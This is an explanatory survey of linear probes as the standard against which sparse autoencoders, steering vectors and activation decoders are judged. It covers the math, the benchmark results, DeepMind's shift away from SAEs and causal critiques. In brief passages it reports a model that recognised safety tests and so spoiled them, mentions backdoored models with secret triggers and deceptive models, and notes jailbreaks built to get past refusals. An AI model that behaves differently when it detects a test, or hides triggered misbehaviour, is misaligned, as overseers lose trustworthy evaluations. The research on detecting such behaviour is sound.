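# Linear probes as the standard for judging newer interpretability methods

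## What a linear probe is and the four ways it is used to judge other methods

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. On its way from an input text to the next word, a large language model computes far too many numbers for anyone to read directly. A linear probe, one of the oldest tools for studying these numbers, is a simple classifier that uses them to predict a property of the text. To build one, a researcher collects texts with a known property, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, records the numbers the model computes on each text, and fits the classifier to them. If the classifier also does well on texts outside its training set, the numbers contain information about the property in a form that is easy to extract.

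Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the tool its name. They attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process*, used "diagnostic classifiers" to test hypotheses about what a network keeps track of while it works through an arithmetic expression. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse dictionaries to language models, which set off a large follow-up literature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, explain that this work is hard to evaluate directly because nobody has a "ground truth" list of the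 concepts a language model uses. A probe's answers can be checked against labels, which is a large part of why probes became the standard for judging newer methods.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result back onto the vector. This running total is the residual stream. Here, an activation means the vector at one layer for one token. It typically has a few thousand entries in a model with several billion parameters.

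Information in these models flows only forward along the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activation at "bar" is the same in both, because the words that show whether it means a pub or a rod come later. So it matters which token a method reads. Kantamneni and colleagues probe the last token of each text, after all the relevant words have appeared. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and for steering, score every token and keep the highest score. Comparing methods that read different tokens is partly a comparison of the tokens, because they carry different information.

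### The linear probe and the difference in means

Write $h$ for an activation and $y$ for its label, 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it lacks it. The probe has one weight for each entry of $h$, collected in a vector $w$, and usually an offset $b$. Its output is

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the sigmoid squeezes that sum into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the property is present. To fit the probe, a researcher picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average cross-entropy over the labelled examples:

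$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right].$$

For an example that has the property, an output of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and an output of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes make up most of the total. This is ordinary logistic regression. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum that isn't the best overall. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout.

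Probes are kept linear, even though a more powerful classifier might score higher, because the score is meant to measure how accessible a property is. Alain and Bengio note that, by information theory, a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet their probes did better on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a fifty-layer image network, the share of validation images that the probe got wrong fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. The network had rearranged the information already in the picture so that a weighted sum could extract it. Alain and Bengio compare this to a photograph of a lion beside a dump of an image file in hexadecimal code. The dump holds more information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. A low probe score therefore doesn't show that a property is absent, since it may be present in a form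 that a linear classifier can't read.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Alain and Bengio found that in an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Researchers now use control tasks to measure how much of a score comes from the probe itself.

There is an even simpler way to get a direction out of labelled activations. The difference in means is the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones:

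$$v = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations. Its detection score for a new activation is just $h \cdot v$. Nothing is left to optimise.

The probe's direction and the difference in means can differ even when both are correct. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the second is pure noise and the first is the same noise plus 1 whenever the concept is present. A well-fitted probe learns weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, because the noise averages out and only the first entry shifts with the concept. The probe has found the best direction for detecting the concept, which is not the direction in which the activation changes when the concept is present.

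### AUROC

Most of these comparisons report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a classifier scores two positive examples 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative examples 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive example scores higher in five of them, all except the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

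With a cut-off at 0.5, the same classifier would get three of the five examples right, an accuracy of 60%, because the examples scored 0.4 and 0.6 fall on the wrong side. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores are on different scales, such as a probe's probability and a raw dot product. But a method with an excellent AUROC can still need labelled data to choose a cut-off.

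### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. If it holds for a concept, the activation extends further along that direction when the concept is present, and a weighted sum of the activation's components is enough to detect it. Wu and colleagues call the hypothesis an important assumption in much of the work on intervening in language models, while Jørgensen and Hansen call it somewhat contested.

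A second idea, superposition, explains how a model could represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A model with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but it presumably has use for many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap a little. For example, three concepts in a flat plane could have directions 120 degrees apart. If only the third concept is active, at strength 1, then a reading along the first direction gives −0.5 even though the first concept is absent. Setting every negative reading to zero removes this error, and this works well as long as few concepts are active at once. Sparse autoencoders are designed to discard negative readings and to keep the number of active concepts small.

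### Three kinds of method that researchers compare with probes

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen give the standard form, here with the activation written as a column:

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns the activation $h$ into a much longer vector $z$. The entries of $z$ are the latents, and the function $f$ sets every latent below a threshold to zero. The second equation is the SAE's decoder, which adds up the directions of the active latents to produce the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training minimises $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent. Kantamneni and colleagues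 worked with dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents. Each latent has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it into the reconstruction. Because the encoder computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAEs as a set of linear probes without known labels. Training needs no labels, and finding out what a latent stands for is a separate step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or a model does this by looking at the inputs on which the latent is most active and noting what they have in common.

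Steering is a matter of writing into the model. A steering vector is a vector $v$ that a researcher adds to the activations at some layer while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. If $v$ stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the hope is that the model starts to bring up the bridge and otherwise goes on answering sensibly. Wu and colleagues have a language model rate each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept appears, whether the answer still addresses the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. They then take the harmonic mean, so a zero on any count sinks the whole score. Whether a steering vector needs labels depends on its origin. The difference in means and the weights of a probe both come from labelled examples, and a third recipe trains $v$ directly to make a set of example responses more probable. An SAE's decoder direction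 comes from unlabelled text, although someone must still know which latent to use.

An activation decoder is a language model that takes activations as input, inserted in place of prompt tokens, and answers in words. The simplest kind has no special training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these, Patchscopes, alongside a decoder trained on questions with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) also trained its decoders, called activation oracles. A user can give an oracle an activation and ask, for example, whether the text that produced it was positive in sentiment. The oracles' training set of about a million examples contains 64,000 questions about a model's hidden instructions, 336,000 yes-or-no classification questions, and 600,000 exercises in predicting the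 text around an activation. Only the text-prediction exercises need no labels. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this mixture as the standard recipe but criticizes the hidden-instruction questions and the text-prediction exercises. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains without questions. One model describes the activation in English, a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The main training stage uses no labels, but the models are first trained on summaries of the preceding text written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The pair accounted for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80% after full training.

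### Four uses of a probe as a standard

Probes enter comparisons with these methods in four roles. The same classifier can fill any of them, but the verdict changes with the role.

| Use | What the researcher does with the probe | If the new method wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival probe | Trains it on the same labels as the new method and compares scores | The method gets more out of the activations than a cheap classifier does | For this known concept, the cheap classifier is the better detector |
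| Scoring probe | Fits it to the method's output and takes its accuracy as the method's score | The output keeps the concept in an easily readable form | The method dropped the concept, or scattered it over more pieces than the probe could use |
| Reference probe | Treats its direction or its predictions as the truth | The method agrees with the probe, whether or not the probe is right | The two disagree, and either may be at fault |
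| Presence check | Uses it to show that the information is in the activations | The method reports something that was there to report | The method missed something that it could have reported |

The AxBench comparison is the clearest example of a rival probe. For each concept, Wu and colleagues assembled 144 examples, half with the concept and half without, and fitted a probe, a difference in means and several other detectors to them. The test set was harder because it included texts that use the same word in another sense. The SAE latents had been trained long before on unlabelled text and did not use the 144 examples, which looks unfair to the SAE. So Wu and colleagues added a version that used the examples to choose the latent with the best AUROC. This version was still less flexible than the probe, which could set thousands of weights, because it could only choose from a fixed list of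 latents.

A baseline can also be too weak, in which case beating it proves little. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by using five kinds of baseline classifier, each with ten settings, on 113 datasets. They then tested how adding a classifier built on SAE latents to this set changed the results, using validation data to choose the best classifier and running only that one on the test set. This is stricter than checking whether any SAE beats the baselines, because with enough SAEs, one will do well on the test set by luck. Decoders are compared with probes too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that linear probes outperformed a decoder by Chalnev, also trained by reconstruction, at classifying activations. The decoder's descriptions of those same activations were specific enough to pick out the right one among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the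 time.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a scoring probe on the SAE. On the training examples, they compared each latent's average value on positives with its average on negatives, kept the 16 or 128 latents with the largest gaps, and fitted logistic regression to those. They used the resulting AUROC as the SAE's score and compared it with the scores of rival probes. The SAE's score rose with the number of latents, which points to a weakness in the design. Logistic regression on 128 latents can combine them to detect a concept that no single latent represents, and this raises the SAE's score. Jørgensen and Hansen use a much simpler probe. They take one latent at a time, measure the fraction of a text's tokens on which it is active, and predict that the concept is present if the fraction exceeds a cut-off. They choose only the cut-off, trying values in steps from 0.05 to 0.95.

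When a probe is used as a reference, a method is judged by how closely its result matches the probe, not by how well it performs. For example, a researcher might fit a probe for sentiment and then look for an SAE latent whose direction has a high cosine similarity to the probe's weights, assuming that the probe found the model's "true" sentiment direction. In the earlier toy activation, that assumption fails because the concept lies along $(1, 0)$, while the best probe lies along $(1, -1)$ to cancel noise. A latent that recovered the concept perfectly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the probe, lower than the 1 scored by a latent that copied the probe's direction.

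A presence check uses a probe to test whether information about some factor is "present in this part of the model", the question Alain and Bengio posed when they introduced probes. Li and colleagues ran this check when they tested decoders on invented facts. They fine-tuned a model on biographies of 200 fictional people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, such as favourite food or country of origin. Then they fitted a logistic probe to the model's activations to see whether the facts could be extracted. On held-out people, the probe was right 18 to 38% of the time, depending on the attribute, and the trained decoder 15 to 33%. (Patchscopes gives one answer per layer and counts as correct if any of them is, so its scores are not comparable.) With ten equally common values, guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the probe's lowest scores are weak evidence that the facts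 were readable at all. One advantage of the probe is that it has no memory of the biographies to draw on, whereas the decoder had been trained on them and could answer from its own memory.

A low score is hard to interpret without a check that the activations contain the information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to raise a decoder's accuracy at reporting a blogger's age, but neither longer training nor their changes to the recipe helped. They suggest that the activations of Qwen3-8B, the model they studied, may contain little about age. Their evidence is indirect. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, is also worse at inferring age from the text than at inferring a book's period or a writer's native language. A probe trained on Qwen's activations with the bloggers' real ages would be a more direct test. If it succeeded, the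 decoder would be at fault, but a failure would not settle the question, since the information might be there in a form that no weighted sum can reach, or there might be too few labelled examples. Karvonen and colleagues had too few examples when they rebuilt the test with invented people, in a version that often had only three to five examples of each value, not enough to train a probe. Their oracles for open-weight models recovered about 14% of the facts, and the closest thing to an upper bound they could cite was the 25% that Li and colleagues had obtained with probes on a related dataset.

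## Three views of what a comparison with a probe proves

When a probe detects a known concept better than any latent of an SAE does, researchers who accept the result can still disagree about what it means. Some count it against the SAE, since a simple classifier did the job better. Others answer that nobody should have expected the SAE to win, because its purpose is to find concepts that nobody has labelled yet. A smaller and more scattered group thinks the comparison proves little, because a high score for either method shows that a classifier can read the concept off the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

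### A new method has to beat a well-built probe

The demand for a strong probe baseline began as a complaint that researchers mostly measured progress on SAEs by proxies, above all reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues object that these proxies are easy to optimise and need not track interpretability's goal of understanding networks better. An SAE could reconstruct activations more accurately without its latents coming any closer to the concepts a user needs. They argue that if SAEs really help the field, SAEs should improve results on "a real, hard-to-fake model control or explainability task".

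They chose probing as that task partly because people already use probes in practice, for example to catch models trained to misbehave on a secret trigger. They also thought SAE probes had a fair chance of beating ordinary ones. An activation in Gemma-2-9B, the Google model they mainly studied, has about 3,500 entries, so a probe fitted to a few dozen examples has far more weights than examples and can easily fit accidents of the sample. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents is less able to do that. So they tested SAE probes in conditions where ordinary probes struggle, with few labels, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. Across 113 datasets, SAE probes gave no consistent gain over ordinary probes.

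The argument is persuasive because Kantamneni and Engels first argued the opposite, in a post titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" In it, probes built on SAE latents beat the baselines on a minority of datasets when labels were scarce, and on a larger share when many of the labels were wrong. The scarce-label test favoured the baselines, because they chose the best of five by its score on the hidden test set, which no real user could do. The advantage still disappeared in their larger study, and they added a notice to the post to say so. Part of the change came from better baselines. Pooling the latents over all the tokens of a text had helped the SAE, but an ordinary probe with a learned weighting over the tokens removed most of the difference. SAE latents had also exposed a flaw in one dataset, where text by ChatGPT ended in a full stop more often than text by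 people did, but logistic regression was just as good at exposing such flaws.

A researcher who hopes a new method will win is therefore less likely to notice a weak baseline. Awareness of this problem has spread, and SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, now includes a version of the Kantamneni probing test, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

The cost of training SAEs strengthens the case. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and co-author of AxBench, discusses it in his notes to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a mock rap he wrote about the quarrel between SAE researchers and those who favour causal interventions. He estimates that reproducing Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, would take more than $200,000 of computing for the training alone, and he thinks the same money could train a vast number of tiny supervised models.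 He also defends benchmarks because they help unfashionable ideas get a hearing, since a newcomer who scores well is hard to ignore. He and his colleagues built AxBench in a few months on what he calls a shoestring budget.

### Google DeepMind's decision to do less work on SAEs

The team that trained Gemma Scope came to a similar conclusion about its own work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced on the online forum LessWrong that they would turn to other research for a while. Like Kantamneni, they were concerned about the lack of a ground truth, and they weren't sure that a model has a set of true concepts at all. They thought an approximate understanding could still be very useful, for example for debugging strange behaviour or catching a deceptive model, but they needed a way to tell whether SAEs were bringing them closer to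 it. They reasoned that a tool that would one day do ambitious things should already do something new on a task that a person could describe without mentioning interpretability. They would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the baseline, as long as they worked in a clearly different way.

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including "jailbreaks", which are worded to get past a model's refusals. A dense probe, meaning one fitted to the whole activation, handled unfamiliar jailbreaks better than a probe on a few SAE latents, the opposite of what the team had expected. They called this disheartening but not enough to change course on its own. They changed course because many other results pointed the same way. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines at probing, steering and "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge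 from a model, while the clear successes came mostly from niche or contrived settings. SAEs also had faults, such as latents that fail to activate on many cases of the concept they supposedly represent. The team argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so hard to find a task on which they win.

They were more careful about what the gap showed. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, so the SAE worked as intended while the probe combined many concepts. Or perhaps the model has the concept and the SAE failed to learn it. Either way, they took the result as evidence against SAEs for the practical tasks they cared about. They also point out that SAE latents helped them find a formatting difference between their harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a text ended in a bracket. They removed this difference before comparing the methods. Otherwise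 the dense probe might have learned the formatting instead, so the SAE contributed slightly to the probe's result.

The DeepMind and Kantamneni results are not two independent pieces of evidence. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote both, and both rely mainly on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (in its chat-tuned version, for DeepMind) and on the Gemma Scope family of SAEs. The overlap is less of a concern because the experiments used different data and Kantamneni repeated the main results on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

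The team has since become more positive about probes and more specific about what SAEs are good for. In a July 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. In December the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and inventing new ones only when those fail. It calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", but advises anyone who already knows what to look for to build a dataset instead. The team's favourite example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become good at recognising safety tests. This spoiled the tests, and the fix that worked best was a steering vector computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,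 a talk given the day after *A Pragmatic Vision* came out, Nanda said SAEs were "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but lost to steering vectors and probes on concepts known in advance. The same month the team released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority, and offers the SAEs as a tool for others.

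The DeepMind team still insists that a method beat a probe on known concepts, but for unknown concepts it has conceded most of what defenders of SAEs asked for.

### An SAE can lose to a probe and still do its job

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's framing of its result in an exchange on X with Nanda and others, which he copied into the comments under the post. Marks welcomed the experiments but thought they tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs represent concepts crisply and completely. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might give probes that generalise no better than a dense probe. If relying on a few sensible concepts doesn't help a classifier generalise, that would be true whatever method supplied the concepts.

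It is worth working through how a perfect SAE could lose. Imagine one with no reconstruction error, in which every latent matches exactly one feature of the model. A researcher now wants to detect something for which the model has no dedicated feature. One of the 113 datasets, for example, asks whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. Say that 300 features each carry a faint hint, with the average for front-page headlines lying 0.15 standard deviations above the average for the others. If the hints are independent and roughly normal, then adding up $n$ of them separates the two groups by $0.15\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, and

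$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.15\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With all 300 hints the AUROC is 0.97. With 128 it is 0.88, and with 16 it is 0.66. A dense probe with enough labels can use every hint, because it weights every entry of the activation. Kantamneni's SAE probes could use 16 or 128 latents, and would lose here although nothing is wrong with the dictionary. Letting the SAE probe use all its latents would remove the handicap, but it would also remove the reason for expecting an advantage, which was that a short list of meaningful latents is hard to overfit.

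A perfect SAE could also lose to a probe because the label differs slightly from the model's own concept. A commenter on the DeepMind post imagined a model with a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which almost always agrees with the benchmark's idea of harmful intent. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels will learn the benchmark's concept, while the SAE can only find the model's. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have their own notion of honour. Understanding that notion helps the general predict what they will do, but it is a poor guide to whether they behave honourably in the general's sense. On this argument, a fairer test of an SAE would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request.

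The choice of layer may also favour the dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments at layer 20 because their baselines did best there. A concept might occupy one or two latents at some other layer but be spread over many at layer 20. A dense probe can make up for this by adding many weak signals, as in the headline example, while a probe on a few latents can't. Choosing the layer separately for each method would be fairer. The effect is probably modest, since both kinds of probe would gain from a better layer.

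Marks went further and distinguished between kinds of baseline. If a researcher uses a probe only as a classifier and ignores the direction it found, he counts it as "a non-interp baseline", in the same class as a text search. This partly defends SAEs, but it also counts against the rest of the field. When a method from outside interpretability beats an SAE at some task, Marks concludes that the task needs interpretability less than people thought. When the winning baseline is itself a way of inspecting the model, as when Kantamneni identified spurious patterns from a logistic regression, the result counts against SAEs and in favour of another interpretability method.

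Nanda replied that users care about detecting harmful intent, so an SAE that cannot do it has a real shortcoming, whatever the cause. He would have been content with an SAE that did slightly worse than the probe, but he took a large gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. That inference is weaker than the rest of his case, because the limit on latents alone can produce a large gap. In the headline example, a flawless SAE limited to 16 latents trails the probe by 0.31 in AUROC.

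The defenders don't all agree on what SAEs are for. The common answer is discovery, meaning finding problems that nobody thought to look for. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovery. He thinks most of the value lies in supervising a model's reasoning when no dataset isolates the part one is worried about. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. Once a researcher knows about the gender cue, she can find the latents that represent gender and switch them off without labelled data that separates gender from profession, which a probe for gender would need. Another commenter doubted that this situation would be common in practice, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into building the dataset. Marks also granted that deleting gendered words had worked well on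 the biographies, which made the example less impressive than he had thought.

### The neutrino model

The clearest case of researchers reporting that a probe beat their method, without regarding it as a defeat, comes from particle physics. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a network trained on data from IceCube, an array of light sensors buried in Antarctic ice. The network's task is to work out which direction a neutrino came from. For each event, PolarBERT produces a summary activation with 256 entries. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on these activations, with about 16 active per event.

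A latent was named after a physical property only if it could separate events with that property from events without it, first on one set of data and then on another. It also had to do so after the two groups of events were matched on five other quantities, such as the number of light pulses and their total charge, so that it could not pass by tracking one of those instead. Most latents matched none of the properties tested. The best latent that passed responds to bright events with little noise. It reached an AUROC of 0.91, and at least 0.79 after matching.

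On the hardest property, a probe on the full activation distinguished events that are easy to reconstruct from those that produce large errors in the predicted direction, with an AUROC of 0.925. No single latent passed validation for this. Probes also partly recovered whether an event's shape was long or compact, explaining between 46% and 65% of the variance in the shape measures, and again no latent passed. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had expected this, because a probe is trained on the labels to predict a property as accurately as possible and can combine all 256 entries of the activation, whereas an SAE is meant to isolate information in separate latents that a person can name and test one by one. They still use the probe as their "supervised reference", which here checks whether the information is present in the activation. Where the probe succeeds and the latents fail, the SAE has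 spread the information out or lost it.

This defence of SAEs is reasonable but incomplete. They claim that an SAE can find candidates nobody had named in advance. It did find some latents that are more active for events from one side of the detector than the other, but none of them passed the checks. The comparison was also uneven, this time with harder conditions for the SAE. They describe the probe's score as plain performance on held-out events, whereas a latent also had to survive the matching.

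The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes the two uses in much the same way. For a known target, it recommends comparing SAE probes with supervised probes on the original activations, giving both the same information. It treats exploration beyond a predefined task as a separate use that may be worthwhile even when the SAE does worse in that comparison. Discovery therefore needs its own test. Potts's objection to using SAEs for discovery is that they have a fixed number of latents, while the number of possible concepts has no obvious limit, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most important ones. When a concept doesn't appear, the researcher can't tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it. Fitting a probe is one of the few easy ways to find out.

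### Neither method can vouch for the other

A third view is harder to attribute to one person because different researchers have contributed different parts of it. It holds that probes and SAEs both describe patterns in activations, so neither can confirm that the other's description explains what the model does.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They start from a ladder of three kinds of question, devised by Judea Pearl, a founder of modern causal inference. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether a pattern in the activations occurs together with refusals. The middle rung covers interventions, such as whether changing the pattern changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether the model would have refused this particular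 prompt if the activation had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

A probe that predicts refusals gives evidence only of association, the bottom rung of the causal ladder. It shows that a linear classifier can decode refusal from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the final refusal, and the probe would score just as well. Joshi and colleagues place SAEs on the same rung, because training establishes only that a sparse set of directions reconstructs the activations well, not that the set is unique or that any latent in it plays a causal part. So when a probe beats a latent, the comparison shows only that the probe has the stronger association. To illustrate the need for a different kind of test, Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings,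 one of them magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

A related worry is that the activations both methods learn from may contain structure the model doesn't use. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Activations have statistical structure, some of it inherited from the texts that produced them, and the model's later layers may never use some of that structure. Any method that decomposes the activations at one layer without considering what the model does next could pick up this unused structure and present it as a concept. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq lists assumptions that people make, including that each feature is a single number and that projecting onto one direction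 approximately recovers that number. A probe needs both assumptions, and so does the usual reading of an SAE latent.

The methods also both rely on human labels, though to different degrees. A probe can't be trained without them, while an SAE needs them only after training, when a researcher chooses which latent to test or scores it against a dataset. Potts thinks labels come in earlier. When an SAE doesn't find what researchers expect, they adjust the training and try again, which he regards as an informal kind of supervised learning. If he is right, a match between a latent and a human label partly results from the researchers' expectations.

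The neutrino study shows that a latent can detect a concept and still have little effect on a model's output. The latent for bright, clean events passed every check as a detector. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues set it to zero, the average error in the predicted direction rose by 0.034 degrees, about as much as when they removed unrelated latents (0.024). Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees. The part of the network that predicts direction therefore barely uses the latent. But when they trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the error, that output did depend on the latent. A claim that a model uses a concept should therefore specify which part of the model uses it and for what output.

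*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, the SAE latents best aligned with a probe for truth were mostly not the ones to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Similarly, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically that, for a broad class of models, observing how latents are associated with behaviour does not in general determine what intervening on them would do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes that closing this gap "requires an intervention, not another measurement of the same representation".

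There are two good replies. First, interventions can also be unreliable tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on a test of causal editing, so a good score there need not mean that the SAE learned anything about the model. Second, if someone only wants to detect harmful requests and the probe does that reliably, it doesn't matter much whether the model uses the same direction. Joshi and colleagues discuss this pragmatic view and don't reject it, but they argue that a detector tested on one set of prompts may fail on the next, and that knowing what it depends on helps to predict when. Whether causal knowledge does make detectors more robust is an empirical question, and their argument makes it plausible but doesn't show it.

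### Three things "foundation" could mean

People who call probes a foundation for newer methods may mean any of three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The most modest view is that probes set a minimum standard for performance. A new method that needs labels, or that is proposed for detecting a known concept, should do at least as well as a probe before anyone accepts the extra complexity. Kantamneni and the DeepMind team defend this view, and the survey agrees with it for known targets. Marks, despite his objections, approves of strong baselines. The standard doesn't apply where there are no labels to train a probe. It also depends on how well the probe is built, and early SAE results looked good because the probes they were compared with were weak.

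A stronger claim is that probes are a source of truth, so a method that disagrees with a well-fitted probe is wrong. Few researchers argue for this openly, but some assume it when they treat a probe's direction as the concept's real direction, or take a large gap in scores as proof that an SAE "missed" a concept. The DeepMind post itself describes a way that the SAE could be right and the probe could be a mixture. The earlier toy activation, with its noisy second entry, is a simpler example of the same problem. A high probe score on clean data shows that the activations contain the label in linear form, but not how the label fits into the model's own scheme of concepts, for which nobody has a known correct answer.

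The last claim is that probes are a precondition for the other methods. This is false of how the methods are built, since none of the recipes described earlier for SAEs, the difference in means or natural language autoencoders involves fitting a probe. The claim has more support as a description of practice, because some researchers have used probes to check that information was present before judging a newer method. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues fitted probes at every layer to see where the information about direction was concentrated. The DeepMind team took the near-perfect score of its dense probe as a sign that the activations contained information about harmful intent. Without that information, the SAE's shortfall would have meant little.

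A logical version of the argument also holds for SAEs, within limits. A latent in the common designs works like a linear probe with a threshold, so a linear probe can also detect any concept that one latent detects at a given token, although a researcher with few labels may not find that probe. The reverse isn't always true, because the dictionary may have no latent for a concept that a probe can read. The argument is weaker for several latents. Each has its own threshold, so their sum is no longer a plain weighted sum of the activation, and Kantamneni and Engels are right to say only that "naively" a linear probe should always do at least as well on its training distribution. The argument fails for activation decoders. A decoder is itself a language model and could, in principle, report something that no weighted sum can extract, so a failed probe doesn't prove that a decoder had nothing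 to find.

### The four questions behind the disagreement

The dispute over detection is about how much follows from a result that few people contest. If a probe reliably matches or beats SAE latents on labeled concepts, anyone who has labels should use the probe. The DeepMind team also took this as evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts in general. To conclude that they don't, Marks would need to see an SAE fail at something a probe cannot attempt.

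The dispute about control is over whether the direction that best detects a concept also changes the model's behaviour when a researcher adds or removes it. If it usually did, a probe's score would be decent evidence about how the model works, and the causal camp's complaint would be much weaker. If it often doesn't, the same SAE could do poorly at either detection or control and well at the other, and a single ranking of methods would make no sense.

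The probe's reliability matters most to those who use it as a floor. A probe can score high through a shortcut in the data, like the brackets in DeepMind's examples, or because a classifier with thousands of weights will find some pattern in almost anything. A method that scores lower than such a probe is not necessarily worse. Everyone in the dispute accepts that this can happen, but they disagree about how often it does.

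A probe and an SAE latent can agree and still both be wrong, because the two methods share assumptions. Both look for a single direction in the same activations, and researchers check both against the same labels. If the model stored a concept in some other form, such as a curve or a pattern spread over several layers, both could find a direction that merely correlates with it. Comparing them would not distinguish this case from one in which both are right.

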